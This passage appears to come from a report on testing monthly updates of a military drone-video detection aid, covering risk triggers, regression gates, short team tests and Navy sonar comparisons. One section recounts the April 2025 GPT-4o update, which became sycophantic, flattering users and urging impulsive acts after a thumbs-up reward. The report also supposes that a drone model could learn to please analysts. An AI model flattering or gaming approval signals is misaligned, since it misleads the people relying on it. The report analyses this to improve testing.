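Paperwork is a bigger obstacle. For systems on DOT&E's oversight list, the Department of Defense requires the test plan 30 days before the test begins, unless everyone involved agrees on another date. With monthly releases, the plan would be due at about the time engineers finished the previous model. Under the slower 2003 timetable, testers briefed DOT&E on their concept at least 120 days before the test and had 90 days after it to report, so the process took seven months, not counting the test itself.

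A program can get one test plan approved and reuse it for every update. Department of Defense Manual 5000.96 allows test organisations to write a plan for one type of test and reuse it in every iteration. It also calls for short reports that keep pace with development. For a team trial, the plan would fix the number of analysts, the kinds of footage and the pass marks, and only the model and the recordings would change between trials.

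A Level II test every month is therefore reasonable for an aid on which lives depend, provided that the test is small and the plan is already approved. A program that can't manage that should release updates less often to the units with the most at stake. Quarterly releases would need four tests a year instead of twelve, but analysts would have to use an older model for longer.

A program could also bring back a distinction from the 2003 scale, which separated failures that would only ruin the mission from those that could also injure people or seriously damage systems. The 2010 table combined the two under "severe". With the distinction restored, an update that is very unlikely to fail, and whose failure would only ruin the mission, could qualify for a test based mainly on developmental data and close observation. A program with many important aids and few analysts may need this option,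 or it will be tempted to call a severe impact moderate.

### Triggers that a program can measure

The likelihood scale is vague enough that two honest people could disagree about any update. Triggers can make the rating more consistent. In Instruction 5000.98, the Department of Defense asks program managers to work with the operational test agency on "clear and quantifiable" criteria. The instruction gives the passage of time and a change of mission as examples but includes no numbers. The limits in the table are illustrative starting points for the drone aid, and all are measured against the last-trialled version.

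| What the program measures | A problem is "possible" if | A problem is "likely" if |
|---|---|---|
| New errors in high-consequence cases | More than 6 in 300 | More than 12 in 300 |
| Alert rate in any terrain | It rises or falls by more than 12% | It rises or falls by more than 50% |
| Output or display | A label, colour or score changes its meaning | The aid gives a new kind of output, such as a recommended action |
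| Operator's role | The analyst has less time for each decision | The aid takes over a decision, or each analyst watches more video feeds |
| Mission or sensor | More than 20% of footage comes from terrain outside the trial | The aid gets a new mission or a new type of sensor |
| Cumulative change | Backward compatibility is below 95% | Backward compatibility is 90% or lower |

If an update stays within all of these limits, the program rates the likelihood of a problem as negligible. If the impact is moderate, a rating of "possible" leads to a short team test and a rating of "likely" leads to a full trial.

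Counting new errors in high-consequence cases deals with the main weakness of overall backward compatibility, which treats all errors alike. Suppose commanders list wrecks marked as working tanks as a high-consequence error. An update with 20 such errors would exceed the limit even if its overall compatibility was 97.8%. But the list includes only errors that somebody thought of, and the footage has to contain enough high-consequence cases. If a test set has only 50 missile launchers and the new model makes no new errors on them, the true rate of new errors on launchers could still be nearly 6%, at 95% confidence.

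The limit on the alert rate is based on the analyst's time. If the rate rises 12% from 40 boxes an hour, she loses about five of the 20 minutes she has left for searching. A fall matters too, because the model may be missing vehicles that she will now have to find herself. The program should measure the alert rate separately for each terrain. If the rate drops from 20 to 10 in the desert and rises from 60 to 70 on farmland, the average stays at 40 while the analyst on farmland runs out of time.

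Changes to the output or display are easy to spot but will cause the most false alarms. The FAA's standard for when pilots can learn a change just by reading about it can screen out the trivial ones. The new confidence display wouldn't meet that standard, because an analyst who missed the release note might not know which scores count as green. Wang and Yin's results with changed explanations are a reason to start from "possible" rather than "likely".

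An operator's role can change while the model stays the same. Suppose the aid begins to file every box with a score above 95 without waiting for the analyst. The old trial can't show how well this arrangement works, because it measured a team in which she could reject those boxes. The update still looks harmless on stored footage, since backward compatibility is 100% and she has fewer boxes to check. This trigger will seldom lead to an unnecessary trial. It is more likely to miss a necessary one, because units change roles without telling the program. A commander who is short of people may give each analyst two feeds on the night shift, and no engineer will hear about it unless someone asks.

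The program can apply the limits on mission and sensor even when there is no update. The table limits the share of unfamiliar footage because a slow move from desert to farmland is harder to notice than a new infrared camera. A new use for the reports should also prompt a new impact rating. If a headquarters starts to plan strikes with reports that it used to file for reference, the impact may go from minimal to severe.

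### Six small updates

The limit on cumulative change deals with updates that are all acceptable on their own. Suppose the program releases six monthly updates, and each has a backward compatibility of 98% with the one before. If every update breaks 2% of the cases that are still right, and no later update repairs them, the sixth update's compatibility with the last-trialled version is:

0.98⁶ ≈ 0.886, or about 89%

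Of the 900 shapes that the last-trialled model got right, the sixth update gets about 797 right and 103 wrong. Overall accuracy could still be almost unchanged, at just under 90%, if the updates also fixed nearly all of the old model's 100 errors. An engineer who checked only accuracy and each month's compatibility would see no reason for concern.

The analysts who used every version would have had time to learn some of the new errors. An analyst who took part in the trial, spent six months elsewhere and then came back would face all 103 at once. If she kept her old habits, the team would score 87.7% instead of 98.0%.

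The table shows how quickly small losses can add up.

| Compatibility of each update with the one before | After 3 updates | After 6 updates | After 12 updates |
|---|---|---|---|
| 98% | 94.1% | 88.6% | 78.5% |
| 99% | 97.0% | 94.1% | 88.6% |
| 99.5% | 98.5% | 97.0% | 94.2% |

These figures are correct only if losses accumulate, which may not happen, because an update can repair what an earlier one broke. In the extreme case, every second update would undo the one before it, and the sixth would be 100% compatible with the last-trialled version. The monthly figures can't show whether losses have accumulated or been reversed, so the program needs the direct comparison with the last-trialled version.

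A short team test should not reset the count. If it did, the program could move its baseline forward a little every few months and never compare the current model with the one that went through the full trial. The drawback is that once compatibility falls below 95%, it will probably stay there, so every later update with moderate impact will need at least a short team test.

The program also has to plan trials ahead. At 98% a month, the third update falls below the 95% limit and the sixth falls below 90%. If a full trial takes six and a half months from planning to report, a program that starts planning at the third update will get the results more than three months after the sixth. It would do better to book the next trial as soon as the last one ends and move the date if the model proves stable.

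### Splitting an update

A program can get round almost any limit by dividing a large change into small ones. If it compares each update's alert rate with that of the previous month's version and allows a rise of up to 12%, six updates at that limit take the rate from 40 boxes an hour to 79. That is practically the same as with the lower threshold that needed a full trial, though no single update exceeded the limit.

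This can happen without anyone intending it. DevSecOps encourages developers to work in small steps, and JITC (2021) listed lower complexity, size and risk per release among its benefits. This is sound advice for ordinary software, since a small change is easier to check and undo. But small steps don't limit the total change that an analyst has to absorb over half a year.

Measuring against the last-trialled version solves most of the problem. In the example, the second update takes the rate to 50 boxes an hour, which is 25% above the trialled version and exceeds the limit. Splitting a change can still avoid a trial if each release affects a different measure. For example, one release might change the threshold, the next the display, and a third retrain the model, each just inside its limit. The person rating the update should therefore read the descriptions of all changes since the last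 trial together, and raise the rating if several measures are close to their limits.

### A program that rates its own risk

In 2010 the independent operational test agency rated the risk, with help from the program office, users and intelligence staff. For systems under its oversight, DOT&E then approved the ratings and the proposed level of test. Under Manual 5000.100, a test team chartered by the program manager rates the risk. The team includes operational testers and users, so the manager doesn't decide alone, but the manager's charter defines who leads the team.

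Small differences of opinion can change how much testing the table requires. For an update with a moderate impact, lowering the likelihood from "likely" to "possible" replaces a full test with a smaller one. Lowering it again, to "negligible", removes the requirement for an event with users. A manager with a release date can easily find a reason to lower the rating by one step. Gilmore's advice to rate high when in doubt favors more testing, but it only works if the person who has the doubt won't be blamed for the delay.

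The 2010 scale can also mislead testers because it has them consider the program's demonstrated maturity when they estimate likelihood. A good record is relevant when a developer fixes bugs in the same code year after year, but it is weaker evidence for a retrained model, because five harmless updates on desert footage reveal little about a sixth that includes farmland.

A simple safeguard is to split the ratings between two groups. The unit that uses the reports can rate the impact, since it knows what happens when a report is wrong. The operational testers can rate the likelihood from the comparison of the two models. The program manager then looks up the level and can ask for a higher one, but needs both groups to agree to a lower one.

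The written record makes this enforceable. One page is enough for a routine update. It should name the new version and the last-trialled version, give the measurements, and state both ratings with a sentence of reasons for each. It should also record the level of test, who made the decision and any objection. If a problem later appears in the field, program staff can use the page to check whether someone misjudged the update or the limits were wrong.

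### Limits without evidence

Nothing in the Pentagon's documents shows that 95% compatibility is safe for a team and 94% is not, so a limit that precise can make a guess look like a finding. The right limit surely differs between a drone aid and a mine-hunting aid. A program can still get some of the evidence it needs, starting with how much a model changes by chance.

Engineers can retrain the same model several times on the same data, with a different random starting point each time. Suppose the change in starting point alone produces new errors in 1% of the high-consequence cases. Any retraining would then produce about three new errors in a set of 300. A rule that required a test after a single new error would be triggered by 95% of updates, and people would soon ignore it. If the rule required a test only after more than six new errors, chance alone would trigger it about 3% of the time.

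With the higher limit, the program will also miss more real problems. If an update raises the true rate of new errors from 1% to 2%, the program will detect the change only about 39% of the time, compared with about 95% if the rate rises to 4%. More footage would improve these odds. In the meantime, someone should watch the clip of every high-consequence error, whatever the count, because three errors that all involve school buses matter more than seven unrelated ones.

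The program needs results from analysts to learn how much a given number of new errors harms the team, because chance variation in the model does not show this. It can collect some in its next full trial. If the testers switch a quarter of the 96 runs to an older version that the analysts already know, they can measure how much performance drops when the analysts change models and compare the drop with the number of new errors. This would use 48 of the 192 hours of analyst time and leave fewer runs for the main question, but it would give the program at least one limit based on its own analysts' results.

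## What regression testing of the model can and cannot show

In regression testing, engineers run the old and new models on the same footage. Most of the limits in the decision procedure depend on the results. These tests can show overnight how an update changes what the analyst sees, but not how she will respond. A program can use them to stop a bad update, and sometimes to justify releasing an update without a new team trial, as long as the tests measure more than accuracy.

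### Why a model is harder to retest than software

When a programmer changes how the drone aid saves a report, the code that draws the boxes stays the same. Software tools can trace which other parts depend on the changed code, and the programmer reruns the tests for those parts. But retraining can adjust all of a model's internal values at once, so retraining on a month of farmland footage may change how the model labels a tank in the desert. *Test & Evaluation Best Practices for Machine Learning-Enabled Systems* (Chandrasekaran, Cody and colleagues, 2023) points out that a revision can consist entirely of new training data. In that case there may be no changed code to inspect.

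The same code and data can produce different models, because training usually starts from random values and takes the examples in random order. Bhojanapalli, Wilber and colleagues (2021), in *On the Reproducibility of Neural Network Predictions*, repeatedly trained the same classifier on ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs. Each version was right about 76% of the time, but two versions typically disagreed on 15% of the images. Even among correctly classified images, about 6% of the answers differed. In another test, with smaller images, the researchers fixed the starting values and the order of the examples. Repeat runs on ordinary processors then gave identical models, but on graphics processors, the usual hardware for training, the models still disagreed on 3.7% of the images.

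Monthly retraining also changes the data, which can add to the disagreement. Prastalo and Jablonka (2026), in *Reducing cross-sample prediction churn in scientific machine learning*, trained small networks on different random samples of the same chemistry data. Depending on the task, two networks differed on average by 1.3 to 4.2 points in accuracy but disagreed on 8% to 22% of the molecules. The largest training set had fewer than 5,000 molecules, so a model trained on a large video archive would probably change less.

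A passed test is therefore weaker evidence about untested cases than it would be for ordinary software. According to the Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025), no theory of machine learning lets testers predict results between or beyond test points. *Predicting is not Understanding* (2022) shows that models can be trained to perform alike on familiar data but behave differently on unfamiliar data. Two versions of the drone model could likewise give the same results on desert video but different results on farmland video.

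A new alert threshold is easier to test than a retrained model because it leaves the model's scores unchanged. Engineers can list every box that the change adds or removes on any footage they have, and a lower threshold can only add boxes.

### Building the gate

A regression gate is a set of tests with pass marks that an update must meet before release. It starts with a withheld test set, labelled footage that independent testers keep from the developers. The testers should withhold whole recordings, because neighbouring frames are nearly identical and the next frame would be too easy a test for a model trained on the one before. *Risk-based test framework for LLM features in regulated software* (2026) recommends a small, frozen set of cases from core tasks and past failures. It covers language models and recommends rerunning the set whenever the model, its instructions or its reference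 documents change. This advice would matter if a language model turned the analyst's boxes into a report.

A vendor's own results can't replace this test set. Language model providers publish release notes but rarely disclose what got worse, according to *Test Before You Deploy* (2026).

Testers should then split the results by vehicle type, terrain and weather. Cacioli (2026), in *Beyond the Mean*, asked two versions of the language model Llama the same 2,000 exam questions, ten times each. The newer version scored 1.6 points higher overall, but it was reliably better on 11.0% of the questions and reliably worse on 10.3%. It did worse in physics and better in law, economics and psychology. A similar comparison of two Qwen models found 12.7% of questions reliably worse, but chance alone could have produced that many.

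The same study shows why testers should run each case several times if a model's answers vary. For Llama, a single run per question missed 42% of the questions on which performance had reliably changed, and a quarter of the changes it flagged were within the range of chance. Three runs per question would have been enough for fairly reliable scores.

Next, the testers count the new errors. They should also count the cases where both models are wrong in different ways, which backward compatibility does not cover. *MUSCLE* argues that such changes matter because users learn to cope with familiar mistakes. For example, an analyst may know that when the old model reports a "missile launcher" beside a barn, it is usually a farm trailer. That knowledge doesn't help if the new model calls the trailer a tank.

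These counts need labels, which take people time to produce. *RADE* (2026) proposes a simpler statistic, the share of inputs for which two versions produce different outcomes. Engineers could calculate it on last week's unlabelled footage and ask people to label only the clips where the versions differ. A high value isn't necessarily a failure, because the new version may be correcting old errors. The statistic also misses changes within an outcome. If the outcomes are "box" and "no box", it won't count a vehicle that the old version labelled a truck and the new version labels a tank.

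To measure the alert rate, the testers need continuous video, including its long empty stretches. A set of 1,000 selected shapes can show how often the model labels a shape correctly, but not how many boxes an hour the analyst will have to check.

They also need enough boxes at each level of confidence to see whether a given score still corresponds to the same accuracy. In the earlier example, the accuracy of boxes with a score above 80 fell from 97% to 90%. With 100 such boxes from each model, the 95% interval for the drop runs from almost zero to 14 percentage points. With 400 from each, it is about 4 to 10 points.

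Robustness tests alter the footage in ways that should not change the answer, such as by adding haze or a slight tilt. *Alteron* (Hossain, Chowdhury and Fuad, 2026) presents a release gate that runs such tests on text classifiers. In one test, retraining raised accuracy from 46% to 73%. The testers then added stray spaces to 7,513 cases that both versions had got right. The old version kept its answer in 69% of them and the new one in only 45%, so the tool blocked the release.

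The results are also relevant to shrinking a model to fit on an aircraft. Training a smaller model to imitate a larger one caused the most failures, while storing the model's values with less precision caused only one. The pilot study tested only one family of text models, so a drone program would have to repeat it on its own model.

As in the decision procedure, the gate should compare the update with both the version now in use and the last-trialled version. Hossain and colleagues compare each update only with the last accepted version, and an accepted update becomes the new baseline. A military program that copied their tool would need to add the comparison with the last-trialled version.

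### How an accuracy test passes the harmful update

In the 1,000-case example, the new model fixes 50 of the old model's errors and makes 20 new ones. Its accuracy rises from 90% to 93%, so a careful statistician who tested only accuracy would approve the update. But the team's score initially falls from 98.0% to 96.0%.

Because both models judged the same shapes, the right method is a paired test, which uses only the cases where one model is right and the other wrong. With *b* fixed errors, *c* new errors and *n* cases, the gain in accuracy and its standard error are:

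gain = (*b* − *c*) ÷ *n* = (50 − 20) ÷ 1,000 = 3.0 points

standard error = √(*b* + *c* − (*b* − *c*)² ÷ *n*) ÷ *n* = √69.1 ÷ 1,000 ≈ 0.83 points

The 95% interval is the gain plus or minus 1.96 standard errors, or about 1.4 to 4.6 points. If the two models were equally accurate, a difference this large would arise by chance less than once in a thousand tests. Treating the results as two separate samples would discard information and widen the interval to 0.6–5.4 points.

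The test result is correct because the new model is more accurate. Testing on more footage would only strengthen the case for approval. With 10,000 cases in the same proportions, the interval would narrow to between 2.5 and 3.5 points, but the team would still lose two points. The interval also doesn't distinguish harmless updates from harmful ones. A model with the same gain and no new errors would pass, but so would one with 70 new errors that initially cut the team's score to 91.0%.

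The interval also assumes that the 1,000 shapes are independent, but shapes from the same recording seldom are. Suppose they come from 40 recordings with 25 shapes each, and the differences between the models are correlated at 0.1 within a recording. The interval then widens to between about zero and six points. Testers should therefore count recordings as well as shapes when they decide how much footage they need.

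To see which other tests would flag the update, suppose all 20 new errors involve wrecks on open ground and all 50 fixed errors involve farm trailers.

| Type of shape | Number | Old model right | New model right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Farm trailers | 150 | 80 | 130 |
| Wrecks on open ground | 60 | 58 | 38 |
| Everything else | 790 | 762 | 762 |
| Total | 1,000 | 900 | 930 |

The model's accuracy on wrecks falls from 97% to 63%, so a rule that accuracy may not fall by more than five percentage points on any type of shape would block the update. But if the 20 new errors were spread over 20 types, with many cases of each, no type would lose that much. The analyst would still accept all 20 errors, and the team would still lose two points.

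A limit on the total number of new errors covers both situations. If the analyst keeps her old habits, the team loses one correct answer for each new error on a shape where she used to trust the model. A program that can accept a temporary loss of one percentage point should therefore allow at most ten new errors in 1,000 cases.

| Rule | New errors all wrecks | New errors spread over 20 types |
|---|---|---|
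| The interval for the gain in accuracy is above zero | Pass | Pass |
| Backward compatibility is at least 95% | Pass | Pass |
| No type loses more than five points | Fail | Fail only if a type has few cases |
| At most ten new errors in 1,000 cases | Fail | Fail |

The 95% limit on compatibility was meant to catch cumulative change, but it is too loose here because it allows 45 new errors, enough to lower the team's performance by 4.5 points.

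With the limit of ten, a model whose true rate of new errors is 2% will pass about 1% of the time, and one whose true rate is 0.5% will fail about 1% of the time. Chance differences between training runs are a harder problem, because they may produce more than ten new errors. If the drone model varied as much as the ImageNet classifiers, the limit would block nearly every retraining, and the program would have to relax the limit or train the model differently.

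### Training methods that reduce new errors

Researchers often call new errors "negative flips". *Positive-Congruent Training* (2020) measures them as a share of all test cases, which gives 2.0% in the 1,000-case example. To reduce them, it proposes training the new model to imitate the old one mainly where the old one was right, so that the new model copies fewer mistakes.

A common kind of military update adds new types of object. Ricci, Biondi and colleagues (2025) later showed, in *Mitigating Negative Flips via Margin Preserving Training*, that learning new types can make a model worse at the old ones. On ImageNet, ordinary retraining with additional types raised the error rate on the original types from 25.6% to 28.4%. Their method gives the new types a scoring bonus during training, which forces the model to separate the old types by a wider margin, and removes the bonus afterwards.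 The model also learns from the old model and from a new one trained in the ordinary way.

The method cut the rate of new errors from 9.2% to 6.1% and lowered the error rate on the original types to 24.7%. Overall accuracy hardly changed. A variant prevented slightly more new errors but raised the overall error rate from 32.9% to 34.1%, so engineers should check how each further reduction in new errors affects the overall error rate.

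Averaging several models can help more if the aid's computer can run them. Prastalo and Jablonka trained five networks on different random samples and averaged their outputs, which cut the disagreement between retrainings by 40% to 54% with no loss of accuracy but took five times the computing. Another method, which trained two networks together and penalised disagreement between them, reduced disagreement by a median of 45% more than averaging two networks trained separately. Averaging networks trained on the same sample gave no consistent benefit, so the improvement came from variety in the data.

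*Backward Compatibility During Data Updates by Weight Interpolation* (2023) addresses retraining on an enlarged data set, much as the drone program does each month. Its method blends the internal values of the old and new models into one model, so there is no need to run both.

For language models, *MUSCLE* trains a small add-on that follows the old model where the new one would go wrong, which reduces new errors by up to 40%. A program could instead send risky questions back to the old model. *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates* tested this by returning the riskiest 10% of questions. Only one of the three cases it describes in detail showed a clear net gain, of 1.8 points. Returning questions to the old model also lost some of the new model's improvements. The best warning signal differed between tasks and updates, so an analyst should not rely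 on such a signal to flag answers that an update may have broken.

A newer approach limits what an update can do. In *Multimodal Abstention That Preserves Acquired Correct Answers* (2026), a model that answers questions about images can withhold an answer but not replace it. The researchers used separate images to set the threshold for withholding, to limit the loss of correct answers. A drone update of this kind could remove some correct detections but not relabel a wreck as a working tank.

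None of these methods removes the need for a gate. If a method cut the 20 new errors by a third, to about 13, the team would score 96.7% just after the update instead of 96.0%. If it cut them by half, the update would barely meet the limit of ten, and the team would still lose a percentage point at first.

### How a gate decays

Suppose the drone model classifies 95% of shapes correctly in the desert and 75% on farmland, and the test set is 90% desert. The model scores 93%. If half the missions are now over farmland, the model is right only 85% of the time for the analysts using it, but it still scores 93% at the gate every month.

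Chandrasekaran and colleagues recommend regular updates to test data for this reason. But if testers replace the whole set, they can't tell whether a change in the score comes from the model or the footage. *RADE* suggests testing each update on both a permanent set and a fresh one. The program should report the two results separately. Testers shouldn't pick only the footage easiest to label, or the fresh set will leave out the half-hidden vehicles that cause the most trouble.

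Reusing the same withheld footage weakens a gate even if the developers never see it. Suppose they submit 20 candidate models that are all exactly as accurate as the old one. If the results vary independently, the chance that at least one shows a statistically significant gain is about 40%. This can happen without any cheating, since developers would naturally put forward the version that did best. The program can limit the number of submissions and keep a second withheld set for the version it intends to release. Detailed feedback makes the problem worse, but without it the developers may not know what to fix. One compromise is to tell them which type of shape the model failed on and then test the repair on different recordings of that type.

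The frozen set also contains only what the enemy has done so far. Adding deceptive images from last year helps, but many of them will have been designed to fool the old model. *Robustness-Congruent Adversarial Training for Secure Machine Learning Model Updates* (Angioni, Demetrio and colleagues, 2024) tested image classifiers on pictures with small changes meant to cause errors. Newer models that resisted these attacks better overall were still fooled by some that their predecessors had resisted. The researchers found these cases by searching for new attacks on each model instead of reusing old ones.

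A military gate should do the same and have specialists try to fool the exact version that the analysts will receive. The experiments used digital changes to images, while an enemy has to work with nets, paint and decoys, so the rates in the study don't apply to those methods. Even a skilled team will miss some tricks that an enemy invents after the release.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

An update to GPT-4o, then a main model in the chatbot ChatGPT, passed most of OpenAI's checks but failed within days of release. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that the update had made the model sycophantic. Besides flattering people, it validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive actions.

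Before a release, the company ran offline tests of the model's mathematics, coding and other skills, its chat performance and its personality. It also ran safety tests, had experts try the model by hand, and gave it to a small number of users. The offline results generally looked good, and the users seemed to like the new version. Some of the experts said that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, but they did not identify sycophancy as the problem, and some worried more about its tone and style. No pre-release test measured sycophancy, although the company had discussed the risk for some time and its published rules discouraged it. Managers released the model because the test results and user data were good, despite the experts' vague unease.

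The company's early assessment was that several changes, each of which had looked beneficial alone, might have combined to cause the problem. One of them rewarded the model for answers that users had marked with a thumbs-up. People sometimes prefer agreeable answers, and the new reward probably weakened the main reward, which had kept sycophancy in check.

The release began on Thursday, April 24, and finished the next day. By Sunday the company could see that the model was not behaving as intended. It changed the model's standing instructions that night. On Monday it began a full rollback to the earlier version, which took about 24 hours.

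OpenAI then concluded that there is "no such thing as a 'small' launch". It said that it would treat behaviour problems as grounds for blocking a release, even when the evidence was a tester's judgement and the user trials looked good. It also began adding tests for sycophancy and planned an early trial for volunteers. It had expected the update to be subtle and had not announced it in advance, so it promised to explain known limitations in future release notes.

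The drone aid's gate can only block faults that someone has chosen to measure. Adding a test for sycophancy will help catch the next sycophantic update, but not an update with a different fault. The program should also test the finished version, because engineers who approve a new threshold and a retrained model separately know little about how the two work together. And it should decide in advance what happens when experienced analysts dislike a version that has passed. For example, an objection from two of them could trigger a short team test, even if they can't say why they object.

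The case is weaker evidence about team trials, because the early users of GPT-4o gave ratings and preferences, and nobody scored how well they did a job with its help. A team trial might have caught the fault. The case does show that a program should score what analysts find and report, as well as ask whether they like the new model.

Also unlike a chatbot, the drone model doesn't talk to the analyst or learn from her approval. If engineers retrained it on the boxes that analysts accept, it could develop a similar problem, drawing boxes that analysts are likely to accept even when the boxes are wrong.

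Finally, a military program can't expect to notice a fault as quickly. ChatGPT had 500 million users a week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, and many of them could recognise flattery. If thirty analysts accept a wreck as a working tank, they may never find out that they were wrong.

### If the analyst sees no difference

There is a good argument for relying on regression tests when an update passes all of them, the footage comes from the same region, the display is unchanged, and the new model makes the same kinds of errors at the same rates. It is hard to see why the analyst would work differently under those conditions. If the two versions drew identical boxes at identical moments, she couldn't tell which one she was using, and a new team trial would measure the same team again. However, few updates meet all four conditions completely.

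A test of accuracy may miss differences that the analyst would see. If a larger model draws the same boxes two seconds later, she may already have moved on. Boxes that flicker from frame to frame can distract her, even if the model scores well on each frame. Forty false boxes in ten minutes could make her miss a convoy, while the same number spread over a shift would only be a nuisance. Engineers can measure delay, flicker and the timing of errors on stored video, so the program should add these measurements to the gate.

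If two versions agree on all 1,000 independent test cases, the true rate of disagreement could still be as high as 0.3%, at 95% confidence. At that rate, an analyst who checks 40 boxes an hour for 160 hours a month would see about 19 changed boxes a month. Those changes are probably tolerable if they are random, but not if they all involve missile launchers.

Announcing an update can also change how she works, because it can raise her trust in the model, as it did for participants in the experiment by Pareek and colleagues. If nothing visible has changed, whoever writes the release note should say so and avoid promising an improvement.

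The remaining causes are unrelated to the update. Analysts leave, new ones arrive, and those who stay may check fewer of the model's marks after months without a serious error. Suppose the model still marks 90% of vehicles and the analyst still finds 30% of the ones it misses, but she now accepts 85% of its correct marks instead of 90%. The share of vehicles the pair reports falls from 84% to 79.5%, but every regression test of the model gives the same result as before.

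If the analyst can't distinguish an update from the last-trialled version, a program can reasonably rely on regression tests instead of a new trial. It still needs to test the team from time to time, because people and their work can change while the model stays the same.

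## Short team tests between full trials, and how to schedule them

A program that updates its model every month can't run a full trial of each version, but it can have four analysts use the new one for a day. This short team test takes far fewer cases than measuring the team's performance from scratch. The US Navy has compared versions of its submarine sonar in a similar way for years. Its tests detected an improvement that trials at sea had been unable to show, but the results often came after the software was in use.

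### Testing where the models disagree

A short team test should use the same tasks and scoring rules as the full trial. If the trial counted a vehicle as found only when the analyst reported it within two minutes, the short test should too. Otherwise, a change in the rules could look like a change in the team's performance. The analysts should know the old version well, because new errors do the most harm when analysts have habits from the version before. They should also get the same release note and training that everyone else will get. The test can be short mainly because it uses footage on which the old and new models disagree.

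In the 1,000-case example, the models are both right or both wrong on 930 shapes, and the team scores the same on those before and after the update. The whole difference comes from the other 70, which are the 20 new errors and the 50 errors that the update fixes. The team gets 60 of the 70 right with the old model and 40 just after the update, a fall of 28.6 percentage points. To find the effect on the overall score, testers multiply the fall by the share of cases on which the models disagree:

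0.07 × 28.6 = 2.0 percentage points

At a minute per shape, an analyst can judge the 70 cases in 70 minutes, compared with nearly 17 hours for all 1,000. Engineers can find the cases overnight by running both models on the same labelled footage. They should add any shapes that both models get wrong in different ways, since the analyst may notice the old mistake but not the new one.

An analyst who saw only these 70 shapes would soon become suspicious, because the new model is wrong on 20 of them and the old one on 50. She would start checking every box, and the test would no longer measure her normal habits. Testers can mix in 170 ordinary shapes, which brings the session to four hours. The new model is then right about 88% of the time, fairly close to its usual 93%. The old one is right only about 75% of the time, so it still makes unnaturally many errors. More ordinary shapes would help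 but would make the session longer.

### How much loss to accept

Before the test, the program has to set the largest loss it will accept, for example one percentage point on the overall score. Suppose each of the four analysts uses the old model on half of the clips and the new model on the other half. The testers swap the halves between analysts, so every clip is viewed with both models but no analyst sees it twice. This produces 140 judgements of the 70 key shapes with each model. For the example update, the estimated loss would be 2.0 points, with a 95% interval of about 1.3 to 2.7. The whole interval is above the one-point limit, so the update fails.

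A smaller loss is harder to judge. Suppose another update makes five new errors in 1,000 cases and fixes 35, so the team initially loses half a point. With four analysts, the interval for that loss would run from just below zero to just above one point. A hurried tester might report "no significant difference" and pass the update, even though the true loss could be slightly over the limit. With eight analysts, the interval would narrow to between 0.1 and 0.9 points, and the update would pass. The program should require the whole interval to lie within the limit and add analysts when the result is unclear.

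These intervals treat every judgement as independent. If one analyst misjudges a wreck, the others probably will too, so the correct intervals will be wider.

### What this kind of test misses

A test made of selected shapes can't show whether the analyst still has time to search for vehicles that the model missed. A lower alert threshold, for example, can leave her much less time to search. To catch this, the testers should add an hour of continuous video with each model. The test then takes each analyst six hours, or a total of 24 hours for all four.

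Changes in vigilance are harder to catch, because an analyst is most careful when she knows testers are scoring her. A full trial with long shifts is more likely to show these changes, and field monitoring may too.

The models agree on the 170 ordinary shapes, so if the team does worse on them, new errors can't be the cause. Perhaps the new display distracts the analysts, or the release note has made them trust the model more. In that case, the testers can't assume that the old trial still holds for the other 930 cases, and the program should plan a full trial.

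### Replaying the sea

US submarines use a system called A-RCI (Acoustic Rapid Commercial-off-the-Shelf Insertion) to process signals from the sonar arrays and display them to operators. The Navy issues a new version of the software, called an Advanced Processing Build (APB), about every two years. That is much less often than monthly retraining, but the Navy's method of comparing builds would work just as well for a trained model.

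Khoury, Clutter and Lillard (2015), in *Assessing Submarine Sonar Performance Using Statistically Designed Tests*, report that a Virginia-class submarine searches with six arrays and that the operator's screens cannot show all their data at once. The Navy's main measure of the A-RCI sonar system is the median time an operator takes to detect a submarine once its signal is available for display.

Over a decade of upgrades, sea tests in which two submarines searched for each other never showed a statistically significant improvement, because no test compared two builds and the testers could not control the conditions. DOT&E reported that preliminary results for the 2007 build, APB-07, did not indicate a measurable improvement. For APB-09, it found no evidence that mission performance had improved or worsened. These findings could mean that the new software made little difference or that the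 tests were too imprecise to detect a difference.

Khoury and his co-authors at the Institute for Defense Analyses (IDA), which supports DOT&E, proposed supplementing sea tests with larger laboratory tests. Submarines can record the raw signal from each hydrophone before A-RCI processes it, so a laboratory can replay the same encounter through any build. A fleet operator sits at a copy of the console and reports when he detects the target submarine. The Navy had already compared builds this way, but usually with only a few encounters, and it published the results long after the software reached the fleet.

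The new test compared APB-11 with APB-09 in 120 runs, 72 with the newer build. In each run, one operator watched one recording. The recordings covered nuclear and diesel submarines, loud and quiet targets, and two types of array. Switching the laboratory from one build to the other took about 12 hours, so the designers kept the number of switches low. They chose operators at random and noted each one's proficiency on a 20-step scale. Each operator saw up to six recordings, including one with no submarine, to check for false alarms.

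If an operator never found the submarine, the analysts counted the detection time as at least the length of the recording. IDA (2013) recommends measuring time this way because it takes fewer runs than counting hits and misses. Testers of the drone aid could likewise record how long the analyst takes to report each vehicle.

APB-11 cut the median detection time by 46% (80% interval about 30% to 58%). This was the first statistically significant improvement that operational testing had shown for any A-RCI build, and the gain did not depend on the type of target or array. It equaled the gain from about eight steps on the proficiency scale.

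The laboratory could process only one array at a time, but at sea all the arrays operate together. Khoury and colleagues therefore measured how quickly operators detected a submarine on one array, but not how well they divided their attention among several. A test that shows drone analysts one shape at a time has the same weakness.

In November 2015, DOT&E judged that overall mission performance with APB-11 had not changed since earlier assessments. This doesn't necessarily contradict the laboratory result, because operators can detect a submarine sooner without the crew winning more encounters, and the sea tests may again have been too imprecise to show a gain.

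The next comparison used 60 recordings and 20 fleet operators. According to DOT&E's fiscal 2017 report on the system, preliminary analysis showed that operators detected and classified submarines faster with APB-13 than with APB-11. But DOT&E could not determine how this would affect a mission, because neither submarine in a recording can change course in response to what the operator finds. In 2018, DOT&E concluded that APB-13 performed better than its predecessor, and recommended that the Navy keep using laboratory comparisons to supplement tests at sea.

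For the drone aid, how much this limit matters depends on the analyst's job. If she only watches video and writes reports, a replay is close to her real work. If she can also ask the drone's pilot to circle back for another look, the replay leaves out one of the main ways she catches errors.

### Tests that start too late

The Navy used to issue a sonar build every year. DOT&E objected that this pace prevented adequate testing and made it harder to fix faults in earlier builds. It wanted the Navy to issue a build only after finishing the tests and crew training. The pace also caused problems for crews. DOT&E wrote that the features of APB-04 "appear untapped" because of reliability failures or a lack of training.

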